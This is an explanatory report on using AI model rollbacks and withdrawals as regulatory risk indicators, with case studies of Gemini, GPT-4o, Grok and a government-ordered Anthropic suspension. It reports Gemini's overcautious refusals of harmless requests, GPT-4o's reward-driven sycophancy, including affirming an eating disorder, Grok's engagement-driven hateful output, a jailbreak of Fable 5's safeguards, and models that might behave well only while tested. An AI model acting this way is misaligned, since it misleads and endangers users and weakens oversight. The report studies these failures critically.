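# Model rollbacks and post-release withdrawals as indicators of frontier AI risk

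## What a rollback is and what a safety indicator does

A rollback replaces a released version of an AI model, or of its instructions, with an earlier version. Developers also undo releases by switching features off while they work on a fix, shutting products down for good, and closing a service to particular groups of users. The term "reversal" covers all of these steps.

Rollbacks and withdrawals appeal as evidence to regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because many of them happen in public and each one means that a company has reconsidered something it had already released. Whether regulators could learn anything from counting them depends on how companies release and correct models, and on how regulators of other dangerous technologies use numbers to decide what to investigate.

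### How a hosted model reaches its users

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people use the model through an app or through an interface that other companies' software can call. The developer can change a hosted model at any time without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch.

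The same post describes how OpenAI prepares an update. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on example answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the company scores them on whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Staff often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate update.

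The candidate goes through pre-release assurance, which consists of the tests, reviews and approvals meant to show whether a model is fit to release. In May 2025, OpenAI's process included automated tests with fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model to catch problems that automated tests miss, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations covered malicious use and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier, OpenAI also tested for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses. The last step was a trial on a small share of users, in which the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns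 of use.

Only some of these checks could stop a release. The safety evaluations could, but they dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. OpenAI measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mainly to track its own progress, and it could overrule its expert testers' doubts. After the GPT-4o rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and in some cases to run an opt-in trial first. A regulator told by a company that a model passed its tests would want to know which tests could have blocked its release.

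*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) explains why even thorough testing misses some faults. People use these models in more ways than any test can cover. Some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with people determined to misuse it, some harms build up slowly, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A serious fault that gets past the checks and reaches users is an escaped defect. The paper distinguishes risks that the checks missed from dangers that arise later, when users find ways to extend a released model, for instance by connecting it to tools or running it as an autonomous agent. Either can lead to a reversal, but a danger that nobody could have tested for at launch is weak evidence that the original tests were poor.

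### The layers at which a developer can undo a release

A hosted model is a stack of parts, and the developer can often reverse a change in one part without touching the others.

At the lowest level, a developer can restore the previous version's weights if it has kept them, which removes everything the update introduced, good and bad. This can take time. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, the switch took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. Restoring the older version also helps only if that version is sound. When that is in doubt, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing earlier versions too.

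The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. An engineer can edit it without retraining the model. OpenAI did this late on the Sunday night before the rollback, to reduce the harm quickly because the rollback would take longer. Such an edit is only a partial fix, since the tendencies that training produced remain in the weights.

A safety filter is separate software that screens users' requests or the model's answers and blocks material such as code that looks like malware. The developer can tighten it for every user of a hosted model, but the model can still produce the blocked material, and people look for ways around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which attackers get past a company's filters faster than the company can patch them, and the company eventually removes the model altogether.

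Features are the functions through which people use a model, such as image generation, web browsing or a photo tool inside an app. Switching one off ends exposure to it and leaves the rest of the product running. Companies sometimes do this soon after launch. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a single day.

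The outermost layer is access, meaning who may use the model and how much. Developers can block individuals, cap the number of requests per hour, or limit access to approved customers such as emergency services. Blocking a user ends all of that person's access but leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. At the extreme, developers can close the service to everyone, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta did with Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite both cases, point out that neither product had existed long enough for many other applications to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once more applications do.

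Those 16 hours and three days include the time the companies took to notice a problem and decide what to do. Time to reversal also includes this, since it runs from the first credible sign of a fault until users are no longer exposed to it. The mechanical work may take up only a small part of that time. A company deciding whether to act has to weigh lost revenue, damage to its reputation, legal exposure, customers whose own products may break, and the chance that a less careful competitor will take the business.

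None of these remedies works on copies of a model whose weights the developer has published for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can post it elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer gives up over each downloaded copy, including the ability to monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Whoever holds the copy can remove its safety mechanisms and share the result. The developer may publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A low count of reversals therefore means little for a company that mainly publishes weights, because there is little it could reverse.

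### Rollback, pause, withdrawal, reinstatement

A rollback restores an earlier version of a model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that ChatGPT users were again using an older GPT-4o, after an update had made the model too flattering. A new version that repairs the fault is a fix, not a rollback, even if users notice no difference.

In a pause, the developer switches off a feature or model and says it intends to bring it back. In January 2026, for example, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a version for them (Diallo, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, 2026).

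In a withdrawal, a company takes a released model or feature out of service, either by choice or because it was ordered to, and need not replace it with an earlier version. In July 2026, for example, Meta removed an Instagram AI feature after complaints about privacy, as Lacsina described in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. A pause differs from a withdrawal only in the company's stated intention, so for some time outsiders have to take the company's word for which it is.

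Reinstatement is the return of a paused or withdrawn model or feature to users. For example, Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again in 2024, some months after pausing that function. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers test the fix before they restore service, and perhaps ask outsiders to certify the results.

### Indicators and thresholds

An indicator is a number that an organisation reports at regular intervals to show whether it is keeping risk under control. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for chemical plants and similar sites, distinguishes leading from lagging indicators. A leading indicator, such as the share of valve inspections completed on time, comes from routine checks that people are carrying out essential safety tasks as intended. A lagging indicator, such as the number of leaks,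 shows that the plant has failed to achieve a desired safety outcome.

HSE includes near misses, where a control fails but no one is hurt, on the grounds that chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic. It tells companies to set one leading and one lagging indicator for each critical control, because a firm that tracks only its failures discovers a weakness only after something has gone wrong.

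Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, calls the distinction between leading and lagging indicators problematic, and it is hard to apply to reversals. A reversal that follows an escaped defect is a lagging indicator for pre-release assurance, which has already failed by then. It might also be a leading indicator of serious accidents, if developers that often reverse small releases later turn out to have them. Supporting that claim would require a record of reversals and later accidents.

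An indicator becomes a regulatory tool when someone sets a threshold for it, the value at which the regulator looks more closely or acts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies this idea to AI developers. It treats a model's capability level as the most important indicator of risk, with precise thresholds that trigger safeguards, and sets separate targets for how well the safeguards must work. A count of reversals probably belongs with the indicators for safeguards, since it concerns how well a control performs.

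The US Reactor Oversight Process is a long-running system of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced it in 2000 to replace an assessment scheme that had a reputation for being subjective and inconsistent. Every quarter, commercial reactor operators report on unplanned shutdowns, safety system failures, performance in emergency drills and other measures, and the agency posts most of the figures on its website, as the NRC's *ROP Framework* explains. Reporting is voluntary, but inspectors check the data and the agency can penalise inaccurate reports. Thresholds divide the results into four colour bands. Green is the normal range, white is outside that range but still acceptable, and yellow and red indicate progressively smaller safety margins. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency set the edge of the green band so that about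 95% of plants had historically fallen inside it. Where it could, it based the higher thresholds on calculated risk. Yellow begins where a plant's performance would add about one chance in 100,000 per year of core damage, and red where it would add one in 10,000. Some indicators have no yellow or red band because the agency could not connect them to risk data.

The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out in advance how oversight increases, step by step, when a plant crosses a threshold. After a white result, the operator must analyse the cause and the NRC carries out an additional inspection. One yellow result leads to a broader inspection and a meeting between senior managers and the head of the NRC's regional office. Several yellows or a single red normally lead to an appearance before the commissioners within six months and an outside assessment of the plant's safety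 culture. At the last step, the plant is not allowed to operate. The extra inspection goes ahead even if the indicator has returned to green by then. Inspectors' findings are given the same colours and feed into the same steps, except that a white finding the operator identified itself does not move the plant up a step. The agency has never expected the indicators to cover everything. When it tried them out on 17 plants it had already rated, they separated the best from the worst but did less well with those in the middle.

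An AI regulator could copy the 95% rule only if it had a history of reversals across many developers, and the risk-based thresholds only if it had a model linking reversals to harm. It would first have to choose what to measure. The NRC wanted indicators that gave a valid picture of performance and encouraged appropriate action by operators and by the agency itself. It is unclear whether counting reversals would do either. A reversal may mean that a developer's tests were poor, or that it spotted a fault quickly and dealt with it. Once developers knew that reversals were being counted, they could lower their totals by releasing sounder models or by leaving faulty ones in service.

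## Reconstructing three reversals: Gemini images, GPT-4o and Grok

After a reversal, the company usually gives the first explanation, and journalists, employees and regulators add to it or contradict it over the following months. Recording each case on a standard form helps analysts avoid relying on a single, partial account and makes the cases easier to compare. The three cases below are relatively easy to reconstruct because Google, OpenAI and xAI each published an explanation within about a week.

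### A record form for any reversal

Ten entries cover most of what a regulator would want to know.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| What changed | The model, instructions, filter or feature that the developer altered, and why |
| When it reached users | Start and end of the rollout |
| What tests had shown | Results of pre-release assurance, including doubts that staff raised |
| First sign of trouble | The earliest credible evidence of the fault, before or after release |
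| Who found it | Staff, automated monitoring, users, journalists or officials |
| First mitigation | The first step that reduced users' exposure |
| Full reversal | When exposure ended and for whom, plus any reinstatement |
| Stated cause | The company's explanation, with its date, and any rival explanation |
| Promised changes | What the company said it would do differently |
| Any repeat | Similar failures in the same product, including in a restored version |

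Each entry should cite its source and, for events within a day or two of each other, give a time zone. If two accounts conflict, the analyst should record both. If nobody has published the answer, the analyst should leave the entry blank, because a plausible guess would hide a gap that a regulator could ask the company to fill.

### Google pauses Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot app, using a separate model called Imagen 2 that could draw people. Three weeks later, on 23 February, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known failings of image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the pictures to show a range of people, since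 someone who asks only for a picture of football players may want to see more than one ethnicity.

On Wednesday 21 February, social media users began posting examples of this tuning going wrong. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) describes pictures that showed the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. One former Google engineer complained that it was embarrassingly hard to get the tool to show white people, and another user found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Elon Musk joined the criticism, and the complaints spread quickly.

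Google announced the next morning that it was pausing Gemini's generation of images of people, and promised to release an improved version "soon". Some headlines said Google had halted the whole image tool, so an analyst who relied on them would overstate what it had switched off.

Raghavan gave two causes. The first was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those that named a particular kind of person ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or a particular historical or cultural context. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, had drawn the same distinction when the complaints broke out, saying that variety suited open-ended requests while historical ones needed more care. Raghavan's second cause was that the model had, over time, become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless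 requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

The first fault put the wrong people in the picture, and the second left the user with no picture. Raghavan did not say whether the model became more cautious during development or after launch. If the change came after launch, Google's pre-launch tests could not have caught it.

The account also does not say what those tests had shown, including whether testers had asked for historical scenes or seen the problem. It omits whether anyone had argued for a delay and whether users had complained to Google during the nearly three weeks before 21 February. Google promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. Raghavan promised that Google would act when it identified a problem, but he did not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

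Google took about six months to restore the feature it had said would return "soon", and then only for some users. Its *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would start to return over the coming days, in English first, for subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans. TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after 'inaccuracy' incident* (2024) reported the relaunch on 29 August. Google had replaced the paused system with one that used a newer image model, Imagen 3, and had added limits. The tool would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and carried out red-teaming, but it published no results with the announcement.

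Free users waited longer than paying users. They gained access to Imagen 3 in October 2024 but still could not generate people, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* later reported the function working on some free accounts. It appeared a few weeks after the stable release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dates it to early 2025, about a year after the pause. The case therefore has at least two reinstatement dates, one for paying users and one for free users, and the second is approximate because Google was still extending access account by account.

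### OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 reversal concerned sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI published two explanations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later added much about what happened inside the company, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

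During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using measures called reward signals. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes, taken together, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

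OpenAI did not publish the formula, but a common method is to multiply each signal by a weight and add up the results. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the candid answer scores 0.2 higher. If each signal has half the weight, the candid answer totals 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The primary signal's scores are the same in both cases, but they have less influence on the total in the second.

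The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once signals that favour it as strongly as user ratings do have more than a third of the weight. Adding one such signal with a fifth of the weight would not change the result, but adding two would bring their total to two fifths, and the flattering answer would score higher. OpenAI's early assessment was broadly similar. It had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

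According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the reporters. By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team.

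OpenAI's automated behaviour tests also looked generally good, but the company later judged that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The user trial was weak too, because its measures resembled the user feedback that had helped to shape the update. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers were good for users.

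None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy directly. The company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the release process. Such a test was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022.

**What the expert testers noticed.** OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. The Times reported a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three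 employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

Both accounts could be partly right, if staff discussed sycophancy informally and nobody entered it in the formal review. The difference still matters for the form, because testing produced only a vague unease according to OpenAI, but identified sycophancy by name before release according to the employees. The analyst should record both accounts and note that the contents of the Slack channel are unpublished.

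OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update, citing the positive signals from trial users. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI later conceded that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had lacked enough detail about what had changed.

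Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* named Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI in 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, among those who warned about the behaviour. Other answers were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

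OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it edited the system prompt. The full rollback began on Monday and ended around Tuesday 29 April. The first users to receive the update may have had it for about five days. By OpenAI's figure, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but the company did not say how many had used the faulty version.

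The date of the first credible sign depends on whose evidence counts. The testers had doubts before 24 April, users complained from about 25 April, and OpenAI reached its own conclusion on 27 April. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Those emails concerned earlier versions of the model, so they are evidence of a wider problem, not the first sign of a fault in HH.

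Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the version OpenAI restored as GG, from late March, and report that it was also sycophantic. OpenAI's two posts do not name the version. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If this account is right, the rollback removed the sycophancy that HH had added but left GG's milder sycophancy in place. GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

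The Times reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases are not limited to the few days when HH was live, so the total cannot measure the harm from that update. But the cases do suggest that analysts should not record the end of the rollback as the end of all exposure to sycophancy.

OpenAI's explanation became more specific within days. In its first post, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it described the new reward signal and the decision to override the testers. Besides the changes to launch approval described earlier, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, announce even subtle updates, and list each update's known limitations. An analyst could check the last two promises by reading OpenAI's later release notes,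 but the sycophancy tests are harder to verify unless OpenAI publishes their results.

### xAI switches off Grok's public replies

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When users tag Grok's account in a conversation on the social network X, it replies publicly. People can also use Grok privately in a separate tab. The July 2025 failure came two months after another, which had led xAI to promise new safeguards.

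**The unauthorised change of May 2025.** On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), one user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about killings of white farmers. Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, first documented the pattern. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and that the change had told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and had bypassed its code review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced the explanation in full. xAI did not name the person or publish the text of the change.

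xAI restored the earlier prompt, a small rollback in its own right, and promised three safeguards. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so that anyone could inspect them. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond when automated systems missed a problem.

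The day after the change, Grok also cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same modification, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In February, xAI had already blamed a former OpenAI employee for instructions that stopped Grok from identifying Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation.

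Some reports attributed the May incident to a "rogue employee", a phrase that appears in a reply Grok generated. xAI's statement refers only to an unauthorised modification. A chatbot's output about its own failure is not evidence of the cause, so the analyst should take the stated cause from the company.

The Decoder questioned how much the published prompts would reveal. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected xAI was also using other methods, such as further training. When someone asked xAI to be open about those methods too, an xAI engineer replied "Good point".

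On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, linked the failure to these changes.

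xAI gave a later starting point. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length, it dated the fault to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update had changed code upstream of Grok's X account and had accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions.

By Tuesday Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It falsely claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, linked her supposed surname to antisemitic stereotypes, and said Hitler was the right person to deal with the matter. Extremist users then prompted it to produce more abuse. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

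xAI said it saw the undesired responses that morning and began to investigate immediately. It did not give the hour, or say whether staff, the monitoring team promised in May or complaints from users had raised the alarm. After 16 hours, which would be about 3 pm Pacific time on 8 July, it disabled Grok's public replies. NPR observed that the text replies stopped first, and that Grok went on posting images for a while before these stopped too. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, put the freeze on Tuesday evening, while NPR's report has the text replies ending by the afternoon. Three o'clock on the US west coast is six on the east coast, so the two reports may describe the same moment.

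The pause stopped Grok's public replies, but the private tab kept working throughout. Also on Tuesday, xAI removed the politically incorrect instruction from the system prompt, and that night it announced that it was deleting offensive posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The order of these steps is unclear. xAI turned the public replies back on early on Saturday 12 July, as it published its apology.

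To find out what had gone wrong with Grok, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of its instructions and checking how its answers changed. It blamed three passages. One instructed Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other rules. If earlier posts in a conversation were hateful, Grok tended to continue in the same vein when it should have declined to answer. The company said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the whole system, and published the new system prompt. It did not describe any tests the update had passed before release, or say whether anyone had reviewed it under the checks promised in May.

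Outsiders doubted xAI's explanation partly because of the dates. xAI had added the "politically incorrect" instruction over the weekend, before the 11 pm update it blamed, and removed that instruction the same day it disabled Grok's replies. The outdated lines in the update might still have been the main cause, since most of the offensive replies appeared after it. But both sets of instructions encouraged similar replies, and nobody outside xAI could test them separately.

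The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. It also pointed to Musk's stated wish to train Grok on politically incorrect facts, and to reasoning records showing that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on contested subjects. On this view, the July failure grew out of an effort to steer Grok politically, which xAI left out when it described an accidental code change.

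Musk's own remarks made the official account harder to accept. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which put more of the blame on manipulation. On 12 July, the day of xAI's apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). xAI had said that this underlying language model was not the cause. If Musk was right, removing a few lines of instructions would have reduced the problem but not fully fixed it.

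These explanations can all be partly true. Instructions might bring out a tendency already present in the model, and hostile users might then exploit it. The record shows that xAI changed the instructions and public access in the reversal, but not whether it also changed the model it was using at the time.

### Grok after July 2025

Grok continued to have other problems. Novak's *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (2026) recalls a period when it praised Musk as smarter than Albert Einstein. In August 2026, users got nonsensical replies. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed these to a technical glitch, while xAI maintained that its services were operational. The most serious later case involved images.

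Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). By January people were using them to make fake sexualised pictures of real people, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

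Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* reports that X first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, then limited image creation to paying subscribers. The warning left the product unchanged, and the paywall reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but didn't prevent subscribers from misusing it.

On 14 January X announced technical restrictions for all users that would stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X blocked the generation of new images of real people in similar clothing only in certain jurisdictions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. This report classes the change as a partial withdrawal because X removed one use of the feature and kept the rest.

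The restrictions had gaps. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cited reports that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. The change reportedly applied to Grok's public account on X but not to the separate Grok assistant. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Reuters also found that Grok itself still generated sexualised images, even when users stated that the people shown had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) noted in October. Ofcom's investigation was then still open and had moved on to whether X had met its legal duties.

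What xAI knew before the December rollout is now before the courts. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". New Mexico sued on 1 December. *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges repeated warnings from employees, testers and users that Grok was prone to produce such images, but that the state's announcement does not date those warnings. The company answered the November suits by blaming "bad actors" for abusing the tool, and said that it had quickly strengthened its safeguards in response.

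An analyst should record these claims as allegations. The case could eventually fill the entry on the form that companies most often leave empty, because a court can order a company to hand over its test results and internal messages. If Virginia proves its claim, the form would record a design choice rather than the misuse the company describes.

### The three completed forms

The largest gaps in the public accounts concern what happened before release. Only OpenAI described its tests, and it gave no scores. Google and xAI did not say what testing showed or who approved the release. None of the three companies said how many people received faulty answers. "Blank" marks information missing from these accounts.

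| Entry | Gemini images, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | New image feature, tuned to show a range of people | Training update with a new reward signal from user ratings | Code update that brought back outdated instructions, by xAI's account |
| When it reached users | Early February | 24 to 25 April | About 11 pm Pacific, 7 July; NPR points to a prompt change the weekend before |
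| What tests had shown | Blank | Automated tests and user trial looked good; some testers had doubts; no sycophancy test. Blank: scores | Blank |
| First sign of trouble | Public complaints on 21 February. Blank: any earlier complaints to Google | Testers' doubts before launch; user complaints from about 25 April | Offensive replies by 8 July. Blank: the hour when xAI first knew |
| Who found it | Social media users. Blank: whether staff already knew | Staff before launch, users afterwards | Users and xAI. Blank: who was first |
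| First mitigation | The pause itself, 22 February | System prompt edit, late on 27 April | Prompt edit and halt to replies, both 8 July. Blank: their order |
| Full reversal | Pause on 22 February; return for paying users from late August 2024 and for some free users in early 2025 | Rollback from 28 April, taking about 24 hours | Public replies off after 16 hours and back on 12 July; private tab stayed on |
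| Stated cause | Tuning for variety without exceptions; excessive caution. Blank: when the caution grew | Combined changes weakened the primary reward signal | Outdated instructions; Musk also blamed compliance with users and the underlying model |
| Promised changes | Significant improvement and extensive testing before return | Sycophancy tests, power to block launches over behaviour, fuller notes on updates | Restructured system and published prompt. Blank: any new pre-release tests |
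| Any repeat | Blank: test results for the relaunched feature | Restored version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Prompt failures in February and May 2025; image misuse from January 2026 |

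## Deciding which events to count

The Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok cases are easy to classify because in each one a company withdrew a faulty product, or the faulty part of it, from people who were using it. Many other events are harder to classify. Headline writers use "halts", "restricts", "cancels" and "walks back" for anything from a government order to a cautious launch schedule, so an analyst who counted headlines would count all of these as the same kind of event.

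A reasonable first rule is to count an event when a developer undoes all or part of a release because of a fault. Seven events from 2025 and 2026 show where that rule needs more detail. All seven are reversals on a loose reading, but only one qualifies under the rules below, and the parties to it disagree about how serious the fault was.

### A withdrawal ordered by a government

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive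 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, which carried the Financial Times' reporting.

The government was reportedly concerned that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (get round its safeguards) and misuse its ability to find software weaknesses. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way to do this and told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive then discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order. The directive included no details. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the same department had tested the model and approved it for launch only days before its release.

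Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that it revealed only minor weaknesses, and that rival models could find the same ones. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also doubted the order's logic, saying experts widely agree that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect similar results from OpenAI's and Google's models. The order did not apply to OpenAI's models.

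Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new safety filter before the models returned, and that the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also stopped more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. On 26 June officials allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring it the next day.

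There are good reasons to leave such an event out of a count. An order reflects an official's judgement about a model, so a count that included orders would rise whenever a government became more active, even if models were no worse. Officials may also have other motives. Anthropic was in litigation with the Pentagon at the time, and the defence secretary publicly linked the order to that dispute, although the administration said the two were unrelated.

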